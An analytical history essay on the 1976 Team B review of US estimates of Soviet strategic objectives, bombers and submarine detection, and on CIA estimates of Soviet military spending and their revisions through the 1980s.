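Most American knowledge of Soviet forces came from satellites and listening devices. Team B argued that this "hard" evidence had led analysts to study what the Soviet Union was building and neglect why. Interpreting a weapons programme requires some idea of its purpose, so analysts who did not examine Soviet purposes still made assumptions about them, and these reflected American thinking. The members blamed this mirror-imaging on the habits of a commercial, democratic country long protected by oceans. Americans, they argued, thought of peace as normal and war as an aberration, and supposed that Soviet leaders would rather spend money on living standards than on weapons.

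Team B thought the agencies' habit of attributing American views to Soviet leaders had done the most harm in their analysis of nuclear strategy. Many Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and so saw deterrence as the only sensible use for nuclear weapons. The agencies assumed Moscow agreed. Team B concluded from the "soft" evidence, meaning Soviet military writings, leaders' speeches and Russian history, that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, wanted clear superiority over the United States, and saw their missiles as one tool among many, alongside trade, diplomacy and foreign communist parties.

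Team B's other main complaint was that the agencies judged each weapon or defensive measure separately. Civilian shelters, hardened command posts or a new air defence radar might each look unimportant alone. American intelligence had found more than 700 facilities hardened against nuclear attack, and Team B thought these made sense only as part of a plan to survive and win a war. The members also suspected that some drafters had played down the Soviet build-up because of what it implied for détente and the arms talks.

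Team B often assumed its conclusion in order to interpret the evidence, but small pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if each supports the conclusion independently. On civil defence, for instance, the members saw "no reason to believe" that the Soviet Union would fail to hold casualties to an acceptable level if it continued its efforts. They had complained that no serious study supported the agencies' doubts about the shelters, but they supported their own optimism about the shelters mainly with a Soviet manual and some analyses by the Strategic Air Command.

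Team B's theory also fitted too many kinds of Soviet behaviour. Its members conceded that Moscow had generally been cautious and had backed away from confrontations with the United States, but they attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to fade as Soviet strength grew. Past caution therefore could not show whether Soviet leaders were content with deterrence or waiting for their chance. Team B did make a prediction that could help distinguish the two, however, when it warned of a possible threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983".

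The soft evidence was also harder to interpret than Team B implied. Garthoff describes how CIA analysts in 1961 read secret issues of *Military Thought*, the Soviet General Staff's journal, which the spy Oleg Penkovsky had supplied. They found Soviet officers arguing over whether a general war would be long or short, and concluded that the country's leaders neither wanted such a war nor thought a Western attack probable. Pipes cited the same journal as proof that Soviet strategists cared only about how to win. The dates may explain some of the difference, because Team B believed that Moscow had settled its debate in favour of war-winning during the 1960s. But officers in any country write about how to win wars because that is their job, so their articles are weaker evidence of what the political leadership expected to happen if it started one.

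### Finding submarines

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the deterrent for the Soviet Union to destroy, because it could not find them in the open ocean. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies saw "little potential" for the Soviets to detect or track the submarines successfully over the next ten years.

Team B disputed this forecast by inference. It reasoned that destroying the submarines must be among Moscow's highest priorities, and that Soviet scientists had been working on the problem since the late 1950s. Knowing that they lagged in detecting submarines by sound, the Soviets had put great effort in the mid-1960s into other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or wake. Spending had risen considerably since then. The members wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". They suggested that the Soviet navy might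 already have put some non-acoustic systems into operation and would add more within a few years.

The final step treats a lack of evidence as evidence. As with the blank photographs in the earlier missile example, finding no system could only lower the probability that one existed, or leave it unchanged if the navy hid its work perfectly. Heavy spending might raise that probability if Moscow usually cancelled failing research. But governments also spend heavily on problems because they have not solved them, and Team B did not try to show which explanation applied.

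The one technical advance the members described does not make their argument sound. Americans had adapted a commercial instrument to double the range at which an aircraft could detect a submarine magnetically, to a mile or more. With a range of one mile on either side, an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour would need about 1,700 hours, or ten weeks without landing, to search a million square miles once, and the submarine would be moving the whole time. Doubling the range helps a crew that already knows roughly where to look, but does little for the first detection in the open ocean, which was the problem the agencies had said the Soviets would not solve.

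Team B was right that the agencies had acknowledged serious gaps in their knowledge of Soviet research in this field year after year, yet still made an unusually firm forecast for a whole decade. A forecast that firm, based on such incomplete knowledge, is likely to be overconfident. But Team B then exaggerated the drafters' position. Its members wrote that they were certain the chances of Soviet success were "not zero, as the current NIE implies", when the drafters had written "little potential". A numerical probability would have shown whether the two sides disagreed at all. If the drafters meant 5%, for example, they already agreed with Team B that the chances were not zero.

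The members, who had been chosen for their sombre views, admitted that they could not forecast Soviet progress with any assurance. The Navy strictly controlled much of the relevant evidence, and the members recommended a thorough national review of it by people with "scientific expertise of indisputable neutrality".

### The Backfire bomber

The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union meant its new bomber, the Backfire, for targets in Europe, China and the surrounding seas or for the United States. This mattered for the arms talks because a bomber that counted as "strategic" would fall under the limits.

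Most of the debate was about range. According to Team B, a majority of the agencies thought the bomber could fly about 2,800 nautical miles out and return without refuelling. A recent CIA analysis of twelve flights put the figure between 1,850 and 2,100, and a statement by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Ford implied only 1,600. Team B considered these differences unimportant because every Backfire observed had a probe for refuelling in the air. With two refuellings, even the least capable version could fly more than 3,000 miles out. The United States classed the FB-111 as a strategic bomber, although its unrefuelled range was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

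This was a good argument about capability, but it depended on tankers, of which the Soviet Union still had few. Team B acknowledged the evidence against an intercontinental role. The tanker fleet was small, crews had rarely practised refuelling, training flights were short, and the aircraft were at the wrong bases. Team B answered that a tanker version of a transport aircraft might be coming. American analysts had made a similar assumption in 1954, and most of the tankers they forecast never appeared.

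Team B inferred Soviet intentions from aircraft numbers. The Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfires at two operational bases. Team B forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", which implies that factories would build about 65 a year. The Soviets were also building large numbers of the Fencer, a smaller aircraft that Team B thought better suited to attacking NATO. Team B reasoned that 500 Backfires and all those Fencers would be more than Moscow needed for Europe and China, so it might want some of the Backfires for use against the United States.

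Most of those 500 aircraft did not exist. The members forecast a large fleet and then used its size as evidence of its purpose. Photographs of factories being expanded gave the forecast some support, but anyone who expected fewer bombers had no reason to accept the conclusion. Relying on their sense of how many bombers were "excessive" for nearby targets was also risky, because American analysts in the early 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many weapons Moscow would want for Europe.

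Team B predicted that the factories would have produced 500 Backfires by early 1984, so the forecast's error can only be measured against total production by then. A count of the Backfires in service with the long-range bomber force that year would be lower even if the forecast were perfect, because it would leave out aircraft that had gone to the navy and any that had crashed.

### Comparing the three panels

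The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed all three panels. On the technical questions, it found "mutual give-and-take" between the outsiders and the agencies and judged the outsiders' contribution clearly constructive. The panel on objectives also made some useful technical criticisms, but on the broader issues neither side changed its position much. The committee thought that panel's membership was "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It recommended that the agencies keep seeking outside criticism, from groups that represented a broad range of opinion.

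The panels differed in their questions as well as their members, so comparing them can't show that the balanced panels succeeded, and the stacked one failed, because of who was on them. A missile's accuracy is a physical quantity, and two teams that disagree about it can look for the measurement or assumption that divides them. But no measurement will settle what a government ultimately wants, so even a perfectly balanced panel on Soviet objectives might have ended in deadlock.

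The technical panels may not have been balanced. In a letter replying to Pipes's article, the intelligence officer who had been responsible for the 1976 estimate said that the agencies now chose outside consultants from a broader range of viewpoints than "the B-Teams of 1976". The plural suggests that he meant all three panels. If all three leaned the same way, much of the difference between their results must come from the questions they were given.

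The committee's word "constructive" also describes how the two sides worked together. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, so the word does not mean that the technical panels were right about Soviet missiles or air defences.

On 5 November the two teams met at CIA headquarters to criticise each other's drafts. The agencies made the contest over objectives more lopsided than it had to be by sending relatively junior analysts to face generals, former officials and professors. Pipes recalled that a member of his team asked one of the analysts a question that left him open-mouthed and unable to speak. The exchange impressed the audience but provided no evidence about Soviet intentions.

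### Should a panel consist of critics?

Three members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence added their own views to its report. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He believed the advisory board found the estimates deficient because it disliked their conclusions. He pointed out that the agencies already had a procedure for dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department. He also objected to what he saw as an attempt to turn the estimate into a worst case, because he believed a president needs his intelligence director's best judgment of what is likely.

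Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it natural to pick critics, because the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading and people who agreed with them were unlikely to discover the reason. He argued that a committee that seeks consensus grows comfortable with its own arguments and needs someone to attack them. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. He suggested that a similar experiment in 1962 might likewise have used analysts who had been sceptical of the missile gap.

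The parallel weakens his case. By 1962 satellites had shown that the sceptics were right, and the agencies had cut their figures. From 1963 the agencies' long-range forecasts were too low. A panel of missile-gap sceptics would have pressed them to go lower still, just as the Soviet Union was about to build far more missiles than they expected. Critics of a past mistake are useful if the agencies are still making it, which was doubtful in 1976. By Garthoff's figures, the agencies' forecast range for ICBMs had included the true number since 1970. In their 1975 estimate, which Team B quoted, they had raised the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority.

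Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had examined the procedure but declined to say who was right. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge its quality without judging its accuracy. This is a persuasive criticism of the committee, which called some of Team B's points valid while claiming to take no position on the substance. But it is too strict as a general rule, because a badly chosen panel can be right by luck, and officials have to decide whether to trust an assessment years before anyone can check it. Until then, they have to judge it partly by the procedure that produced it.

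Hypothetical numbers make the committee's complaint that the result was predetermined more precise. Suppose a panel of hawks would report a grave threat 95% of the time when there is one and 90% of the time when there isn't. A reader who thinks a grave threat is 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 51% if the hawks report one. Now suppose a panel of doves would report a grave threat 50% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. If the doves report one, the same reader should go from 50% to 91%. The verdict of declared critics is almost no evidence, because everyone could predict it beforehand.

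The panel's reasons may still be very valuable. If a critic finds a document that the analysts missed, or an assumption they never examined, the finding is useful no matter who made it. Moynihan's defence succeeds if the panel supplies reasons of that kind and others can check them. The most damaging criticism of Team B is therefore about its evidence, and it came from a draft review that the intelligence director's staff circulated in February 1977.

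CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) explains that the organisers had hoped for a logical, well-documented alternative drawn from the same data as the official estimate. It concludes that Team B's view was "asserted, not documented". Even when the panel showed that an official judgment had weak support, it offered little that was better supported. Pipes later protested that the middle part of his report relied almost entirely on the agencies' raw data. That is largely true of its papers on individual weapons, but the final part, on the Soviet Union's ultimate aims, has long stretches that cite no evidence.

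The same reviewers nevertheless upheld much of Team B's criticism after going through the estimates since 1960. They agreed that analysts were mirror-imaging when they assumed Moscow would be satisfied with rough parity. Soviet writings available at the time showed that under Khrushchev, Soviet strategists had considered a doctrine like the American one, then dropped it in the mid-1960s. The same fault had to some degree affected estimates of civil defence and of how far costs would restrain the Soviet military. The reviewers also agreed that the agencies rarely assessed the various weapons programmes together, and that few of their Soviet experts had time to think about Soviet policy in depth.

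The reviewers rejected other charges. They said that on submarine detection and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, the agencies had openly discussed the differences between the Soviet and American approaches and had disagreed with Team B after analysis. They also rejected the claim that drafters had slanted their work to suit détente. In their view, analysts in the 1960s had missed the missile build-up for ordinary reasons, such as expecting production of ageing models to end. The reviewers worked for the institution under attack and had no reason to invent failings in its estimates, so their concessions deserve more weight than their defences.

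Pipes in turn accused the Senate inquiry of being stacked. He wrote that the main author of its report was Harold Ford, who had recently retired from the CIA and later returned. He also wrote that the first draft was full of accusations against Team B, which the committee removed after he and two colleagues protested. The committee reported that it had interviewed people on both sides and had taken account of some of the panel's comments. Pipes has a point, but if Ford's background discredits the inquiry, the known views of Team B's members also discredit their report. Otherwise, readers should judge both on their evidence.

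Pipes also argued that motives have nothing to do with truth. No one accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of ill will towards the patient, he wrote; at most one would seek another opinion. But a patient would badly want that second opinion after learning that the clinic had hired only doctors known to suspect that illness, particularly if the test results were secret. Most people arguing about Team B in 1977 could not see its evidence, so the way the organisers had picked its members was relevant to how far to trust it.

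### How the claims held up

Team B's central historical claim was that the agencies had tended "consistently to underestimate" Soviet programmes. This was correct for ICBMs in the 1960s and for medium bombers. Team B noted that the agencies had forecast in 1964 that long-range aviation's medium bombers and tankers would fall from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970, and that 650 were still in service in 1976.

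In other cases the agencies' forecasts were too high. In the late 1960s they raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would deploy up to 7,000 missile-defence launchers. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union then agreed to a treaty and a later protocol that limited it to the 100 around Moscow. Team B's report acknowledges the high forecasts for missile defence, as well as a tendency in the 1960s to expect new medium-range missiles too early. Both admissions support the staff reviewers' judgement that the charge of consistent underestimation was "far too simplistic".

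Team B also challenged the agencies' conclusion that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were unsuitable for defence against ballistic missiles, citing a dissent from Air Force intelligence about one of them, the SA-5. Garthoff reports that the idea of an anti-missile role for the SA-5 was wrong. American officers could not see why Moscow would want a missile that reached so high, given how American strategic bombers would attack, so they inferred that it must have another purpose. But Soviet planners also had to consider the aircraft of NATO and other countries around their borders. Team B's main accusation against the agencies was mirror-imaging, yet Air Force intelligence, whose dissent it cited, had made a version of the same mistake by interpreting a Soviet weapon in terms of the threat it knew best, American bombers.

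Team B's large prediction is harder to score. The members thought that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 fits their warning of growing boldness, but the Soviet Union did not invade Poland in 1980 or 1981, or attack the Western alliance between 1980 and 1983. The members had added that much would depend on how the West responded, and the United States did rearm. Because the prediction had no probability attached and depended on a response it was meant to provoke, we can't tell from the outcome whether the build-up averted the danger or there was little danger to avert.

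Pipes thought the exercise had been vindicated, chiefly because officials came to agree with it. He pointed to studies under President Carter that he said had confirmed the panel's view, to a new American nuclear strategy in 1980, and to President Reagan's appointment of nearly thirty people from the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that Nitze had helped found and Pipes had joined. Pipes had complained that Team B's critics never asked whether its conclusion was true, but most of his own evidence shows only that the conclusion became popular and influential.

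Even Team B's influence on the estimate is uncertain. Pipes recalled listening in disbelief on 2 December 1976 as Team A presented the advisory board with an estimate that agreed with his panel on every essential point. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected as incorrect a press report that the estimate had turned "around 180 degrees". The officer responsible for the estimate wrote that some changes were responses to the three panels, but that the main cause was mounting evidence of Soviet programmes that continued despite the arms agreements. The 1975 estimate supports his account, because it shows that the agencies were already moving in that direction before Team B first met.

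The panel's views spread mainly through leaks, while the report remained secret. The *Boston Globe* described the exercise in October 1976, while the members were still writing, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page on 26 December, weeks before Carter took office. Newspapers and politicians then argued about whether the Soviet Union was ahead, but Team B had written about what Soviet leaders wanted and had expressly declined to compare the two sides' strength or to say whether the Soviets would succeed.

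Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and Reagan later restored it. By 1986 the agencies were consulting outsiders more widely as they drafted their estimates, but the outsiders served as advisers and no longer wrote rival estimates. The officer who had run the 1976 estimate gave the panels some credit for analysts' increased attention to Soviet doctrine.

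## Estimates of Soviet military spending, 1960s to 1991

In May 1976, three months before Team B first met, the CIA told Congress that the Soviet Union was spending about twice as many roubles on defence as the agency had previously estimated. The CIA's count of Soviet soldiers and weapons had changed little, but it now believed that they cost far more than it had assumed. Critics who thought the agency was complacent found support in the new figure, as did those who thought it was alarmist. Team B based part of its argument on the figure.

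The agency made its own estimates because the Soviet government's published figures were false. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, notes that in the 1970s and early 1980s the official budget gave defence 17 to 18 billion roubles every year. In 1980 that would have been 2.8% of gross national product (GNP), roughly the total value of what a country produces. He calls the official figures "a transparent lie" and thinks Moscow wanted to influence disarmament talks, in which it repeatedly proposed that both sides cut their military budgets.

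### Building a total from its parts

The CIA's analysts used the building-block method. They listed the Soviet forces, with the weapons, manpower and activities of each unit, then put a price on every item and added up the prices. To find the burden of defence on the economy, they divided the total by their estimate of Soviet GNP. James Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes how they pieced together national accounts from Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers.

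Analysts made one set of estimates in dollars to compare the size of the Soviet and American defense efforts. They priced each Soviet weapon at what it would cost to build the same design in the United States. According to CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977), analysts priced most aircraft, missiles and ships with equations that predicted the cost of American weapons from features such as weight, thrust and speed. When the agency obtained a piece of Soviet equipment, it sometimes paid American manufacturers to estimate its cost part by part. For some ammunition, analysts used the price of similar American items. They valued Soviet soldiers' pay at the average for the matching American service, and calculated an aircraft's fuel costs from its fuel consumption, flying hours and the American price of fuel.

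Military research was the weakest part of the estimates because laboratories had little that analysts could count. Analysts estimated its cost from published Soviet statistics and converted the result into dollars. They thought their overall dollar total was unlikely to be wrong by more than 15%, but acknowledged that this margin was a subjective judgment.

The burden on the Soviet economy had to be measured in roubles, but the agency knew few of the prices that the Soviet military paid. For many weapons, it multiplied the dollar cost by a rouble–dollar ratio, usually taken from comparable civilian goods. If a tank would cost $400,000 to build in America and the ratio is half a rouble to the dollar, the estimated cost is 200,000 roubles. But if Soviet factories need a full rouble to produce a dollar's worth of tank, the true cost is 400,000 roubles, and the analysts have missed half of the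 burden even though their tank count and dollar estimate are correct.

### The index-number problem

Even when analysts know every price exactly, their comparison of the two countries depends on whose prices they use. Suppose the Soviet Union has 4 million soldiers and 2,000 advanced weapons, while the United States has 2 million soldiers and 4,000 advanced weapons. In the United States, a soldier costs $10,000 a year and a weapon costs $10 million. In the Soviet Union, a soldier costs 2,000 roubles a year and a weapon costs 10 million roubles.

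| | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet total ÷ American total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar prices | $40bn + $20bn = $60bn | $20bn + $40bn = $60bn | 1.00 |
| Rouble prices | 8bn + 20bn = 28bn | 4bn + 40bn = 44bn | 0.64 |

The two efforts are equal in dollars, but in roubles the Soviet effort is only 64% as large as the American one. Both ratios are valid. Countries tend to use a lot of whatever is cheap at home, so each country's effort looks larger at the other's prices. An analyst can take the geometric mean of the two ratios, here 0.80, but that is a convention and does not reveal a true ratio. The same difficulty affects comparisons with China's budget.

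The CIA estimated that the Soviet military effort in 1976 was about 40% larger than the American one in dollars and about 25% larger in roubles, and concluded that it was larger either way. But the agency had put much less work into the rouble comparison. In *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, testimony to a congressional committee, Abraham Becker (1980) called the rouble comparison crude and expected a more detailed version to reduce the Soviet lead further, though he couldn't say by how much. One obstacle was that Soviet industry could not make some American equipment at any price. Such equipment would have an infinite rouble cost, which would make the comparison meaningless, so analysts would have to substitute the closest equivalent the Soviet Union could build.

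Hardly anyone in government had asked for the rouble comparison. Becker quotes the Air Force's intelligence chief, George Keegan, who thought it "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles". American planners did have good reasons to think in dollars. But they asked for the comparison that made the Soviet effort look larger, and the agency supplied it with a brief warning about the other one. The economist Franklyn Holzman gave a 1980 article the title *Are the Soviets Really Outspending the US on Defense?*

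Some critics focused on soldiers' pay, which accounts for the whole difference between the two ratios in the example above. Pay mattered much less in the agency's real figures, where leaving out all personnel costs in 1976 reduced the Soviet lead only from about 40% to about 30%. Questions about weapons prices were more damaging.

### The revision of 1976

Before the revision, the CIA believed that the Soviet military burden had halved in twenty years, from about 12% of GNP in the mid-1950s to about 6%. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), a *Business Week* investigation of the error, reports that evidence against this estimate had been piling up by late 1974. Spies had obtained prices for some Soviet equipment, including ships, that did not match the agency's figures. Weapons that Israel captured in the 1973 war were more sophisticated than analysts had expected. Soviet leaders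 had also made relevant statements to official bodies at home.

A joint task force from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviewed the evidence. It raised the estimated share of the Soviet military budget that went on weapons and construction from about 20% to about 40%, but lowered the estimates for other items. The estimated total stayed at about 6% of GNP, though the task force conceded that it might be as high as 8%. The cuts may have been justified, but they are also what one would expect from people who were reluctant to change a familiar total.

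Then two analysts, one from each agency, got permission to look for the Soviet Union's own secret figures. Team B reports that a person who had examined the 1970 Soviet military budget put it at twice the American estimate for that year. According to *Business Week*, Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA who later joined Team B, said that officials wanted to "squelch the evidence" until the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on a proper review. Graham was a long-standing critic of the CIA, but an unnamed CIA official's defence partly supports him. The official told the magazine that analysts who changed their estimate every year would attract criticism, which would give them a reason to ignore small pieces of evidence even when they all pointed the same way.

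The new estimates were 40 to 50 billion roubles for 1970 and 55 to 60 billion for 1975. Noren puts the comparable estimates made a year earlier at 29 and 34 billion, so by his figures the estimate for 1975 rose by 60 to 75% rather than doubling. The estimated share of GNP spent on defence rose from less than 8% to between 11 and 13%, depending on how broadly analysts defined defence. Analysts also raised their estimate of annual growth in defence spending from 3% to between 4 and 5%.

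The agency attributed about 90% of the increase to a better understanding of rouble prices and costs, and the rest to larger Soviet programmes. Its deputy director for intelligence, Edward Proctor, told Congress that Soviet military industry was "about half as efficient as we thought". *Business Week* found this hard to reconcile with the figures for 1975.

| Billions of roubles, 1975 | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
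|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

If arms factories were half as efficient as the agency had thought, weapons should have cost twice as much, but the estimate for weapons and construction had nearly quadrupled. The magazine therefore suspected that analysts had also been wrong about how many weapons the Soviet Union was buying, or how good they were.

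The magazine's own history suggests an explanation. The task force had already doubled the estimated share of spending that went to weapons, and the secret budget then led the agency to double its estimate of total spending. Together, these changes quadrupled the estimate of weapons spending. Proctor's remark about efficiency could explain the second change but not the first. The agency's 90% figure may apply only to the second, because the agency compared its new estimate with one made a year earlier, apparently after the task force had finished. If so, the claim was accurate but left out the earlier correction, which might well have reflected more or better weapons.

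Some outsiders thought the new figures were still too low. William Lee, a consultant who had spent eleven years at the CIA, believed the agency also underestimated what Soviet weapons would cost to build in America, which would make its dollar totals too small. Steven Rosefielde, an economist at the University of North Carolina, thought the agency's errors were worst for advanced technology but that this left much of the revision unexplained. Some experts told *Business Week* that military spending's share of Soviet GNP had risen steadily since 1960 and stood at 14 or 15% in 1975.

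According to Becker, critics on the left, by contrast, attributed the revision to pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted a larger budget. A review committee of the House intelligence committee later noted that the CIA's secret and published accounts of the Soviet economy had been consistent with each other for years. The agency is therefore unlikely to have invented figures for public use, although pressure could have biased both versions equally.

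### Heavier burden or no limit?

Noren reports that the revision did not change the CIA's view of the size and capabilities of Soviet forces. Soviet leaders were devoting more of the country's resources to defence than anyone had realised and were getting less for each rouble. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, concluded that they would find it much harder to expand their forces without imposing severe hardship on the population.

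Team B concluded almost the opposite, that the civilian economy had not yet constrained Soviet nuclear forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Every official estimate of Soviet nuclear attack forces since 1962 had stated that economic considerations restrained them, but Team B objected that the drafters had never documented this restraint. It saw good evidence that Soviet admirals, generals and missile enthusiasts competed with one another for money, but none that civilian ministries competed seriously with the military. It argued that the new budget figures confirmed that defence had "an almost absolute first call" on Soviet resources.

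The revision supported part of this argument. A government that spends 12% of national output on defence has shown that it cares more about defence than one that spends 6%, provided its leaders know what they are paying. But higher costs also make further expansion harder to afford. If each missile costs 20 million roubles instead of 10 million, another hundred missiles will take 2 billion roubles from other uses instead of 1 billion. Team B took the sacrifices Soviet leaders had already been willing to make as evidence that further sacrifices would not restrain them.

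Team B also claimed that the low spending estimates had helped cause the agencies to underestimate Soviet weapons. The spending estimates may have reassured senior officials, because they showed the Soviet Union devoting no larger a share of its output to defence than the United States. But when analysts drafted estimates of Soviet forces, low prices should have led to higher numbers of weapons. Noren recalls that in the 1950s and 1960s CIA economists used their cost figures to test whether projected Soviet forces were affordable. In one case they objected that the numbers of fighters and air-defence missiles in a draft were unrealistically high, because building them would slow the growth of heavy industry. If economists thought that missiles cost half their true price, they would accept projections that included too many.

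Team B suspected political bias because of how the estimates of Soviet missile defences changed. In 1967 the drafters stressed that such defences would have to compete with civilian needs. They played the point down in 1968, dropped it by 1971 and gave it little weight in 1972, even when they imagined a huge Soviet programme following the collapse of the missile-defence treaty. Team B thought the changes tracked the American debate over missile defence and arms control, and could find no new evidence to justify them. It was reasonable to ask the drafters for an explanation, but the coincidence is weak evidence of bias, because there were so few estimates and both American policy and Soviet programmes were changing over the same five years.

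Team B and the CIA largely agreed about future Soviet military spending. CIA analysts predicted in *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) that it would probably keep growing at 4 to 5% a year into the 1980s, with or without a new arms treaty, although they expected economic growth to fall to between 3 and 3.5%. But weapons purchases, the largest part of the spending, had probably already stopped growing. The forecast did not look extravagant because ten years of defence growth at 4.5% and economic growth at 3.25% would raise military spending only from 12% of GNP to about 13.5%.

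### The Military-Economic Advisory Panel

A panel of outsiders reviewed the CIA's spending estimates before, during and after the Team B exercise. In a letter reproduced in CIA's *Military-Economic Intelligence*, the agency's director, apparently Richard Helms, invited a specialist in Soviet economics to chair this Military-Economic Advisory Panel. The panel first met in April 1973.

CIA sought panel members with particular kinds of knowledge, whereas the organisers of Team B had selected people partly for their opinions. A later charter, reproduced in CIA's *Military-Economic Advisory Panel*, gave the panel nine members and access to all the agency's methods and information on the subject. Each member was to be an expert in the Soviet economy, in national security policy, or in weapons and the defence industry. According to another CIA paper, the agency wanted the panel to include someone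 who knew what American weapons cost and someone who had used spending figures to make defence decisions.

The Military-Economic Advisory Panel was also a standing body that normally met for two days every May and November, so its members could return to a problem and ask what the analysts had done about it. The panel's *Military Economic Advisory Panel Meeting of April 13-16, 1978* (1978) has a separate section on matters for which members had requested follow-up briefings at their previous meeting. Team B disbanded after delivering its report, and nobody had the job of checking whether the agencies had answered it.

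Yet the Military-Economic Advisory Panel did not catch the largest error in the estimates. Its first report, *Letter to Mr. Edward W. Proctor* (1974), called the building-block method "basically sound" and far better than looking for hidden military spending in the published Soviet budget. Within two years the agency had to revise its rouble figures drastically.

The panel was arguably right about the method, since the count of weapons proved largely accurate and the errors lay in the prices. Its members also knew that rouble costs were central to judging the burden. But they had only a few meetings to prepare the report, and they said that a detailed audit was not practicable. They relied mainly on papers and briefings from the CIA and the DIA, and had no independent set of rouble prices to compare with the CIA's. Their approval therefore added little evidence that those prices were right,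 however expert and impartial the members were.

Some of the panel's other advice was better than its endorsement. It found that the people who ran the agency's costing model shared an "unwritten understanding" of it, but that even they disagreed about what parts of it meant. It recommended a written manual, a technical audit of the most disputed weapon designs and a conference at which the other intelligence agencies could challenge the figures. It also warned that secrecy was preventing the CIA from persuading sceptics inside the government, let alone outside it. Proctor sent the panel's material to the military services' intelligence chiefs in August 1974 (Proctor, 1974, *Memo for Major General Harold Aaron and Rear Admiral E.F. Rectanus*).

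The panel's independence was also limited. In an April 1976 letter, included in CIA's *Background on Military-Economic Advisory Panel*, the agency's director agreed with the deputy defence secretary that the panel should report to him again. The agency was then preparing to announce the revision. The letter also welcomes two new members, a Professor Laffer and a Major Badgett, in terms that suggest the Defense Department had proposed them. Because the department used the estimates to argue for its own budget, it was poorly placed to nominate impartial reviewers.

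By 1984 the agency regarded the panel as an ally. CIA's *Your Meeting with Your Military-Economic Advisory Panel (MEAP), 21 March 1984* (1984), a set of briefing papers for the director, praises the panel for an evaluation "free of institutional interest", but also mentions its value in answering outside critics and its help in recruiting analysts. Three of the nine seats were vacant. Members who return every six months learn enough to ask good questions, but may also grow attached to the people they review. The panel's record does not show how far this happened, because its most favourable assessment comes from the agency it reviewed.

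### The slowdown that analysts missed

In 1983 the CIA revised its figures again. It now believed that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, and that total military spending had grown much more slowly than the agency had been reporting. If purchases had continued to rise by 4.5% a year, they would have been 36% higher in 1983 than in 1976.

Noren describes an agency study of April 1981 that drew on more than forty research projects and reached the opposite conclusion. Analysts looked at the weapons the Soviet Union was developing and at what its military seemed to need, and judged that spending would have to keep rising throughout the 1980s. A review a year later repeated the forecast and suggested that growth might speed up. The forty projects all started from similar evidence about Soviet plans and requirements, which could not show whether the factories were delivering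 on time.

A working group that included five members of the advisory panel found another reason for the delay. In its July 1983 report, which is among the CIA briefing papers, the group explained that figures for the most recent two or three years were partly forecasts because little information was available yet. An analyst who expected growth would therefore include some of it in the latest figures, and readers would then see growth continuing. The group said the estimates could not show whether the military budget was growing faster or slower than the economy in any recent year. But it also thought that figures became reliable after three or four years. If so, the agency should have noticed the change by about 1980.

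The new figures were inconvenient for the Reagan administration, which was rapidly increasing American military spending. Noren writes that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted them. The CIA gave several possible reasons for the slowdown, including technical delays, transport bottlenecks, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. Analysts then drafted a paper arguing that Soviet planners had most likely built slower growth into their five-year plans, but the agency never issued it. According to the briefing papers, the Defense Department worried about how readers would react in 1984, because American weapons purchases were closer to the Soviet level than at any time in the previous ten years.

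The DIA made its own estimates, and the director's talking points listed their relationship to the CIA's among the issues of greatest concern. According to the talking points, the two agencies essentially agreed wherever their measures were comparable. The working group noted that the agencies had sometimes disagreed about quantities of weapons, but it did not examine those disputes because it had decided to review only the prices.

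Soviet forces could keep growing even after purchases levelled off. The advisory panel's 1974 report had illustrated this with an imaginary weapon. A country buys 50 in one year and 20 in each of the next two, while retiring 5 a year. Its stock still rises over those last two years, from 118 to 148. The public argument seldom distinguished between the stock of weapons, which indicated how strong the Soviet military was becoming, and purchases, which indicated how hard the economy was working.

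Even the purchases were an imperfect guide to the burden. The CIA valued finished weapons at fixed 1970 prices, so its estimates missed rising production costs. If a plant used 100 million roubles' worth of labour and materials to make a hundred tanks one year, and 120 million to make the same number the next, the agency's series would stay flat while the burden rose by a fifth. The working group admitted that it did not know whether Moscow had chosen to hold its purchases steady or was using more resources without getting more weapons.

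That uncertainty also makes it harder to judge Team B's prediction. Team B had predicted that the civilian economy would not hold back Soviet nuclear forces, but it allowed for technical and production limits. The prediction was wrong if planners slowed purchases to spare the economy, but if purchases stalled because missiles and aircraft were hard to make, Team B could say it had allowed for that. Fuel shortages and congested railways are harder to classify because they affected the whole economy. Team B's claim also concerned nuclear forces, while the 1983 figures covered all weapons.

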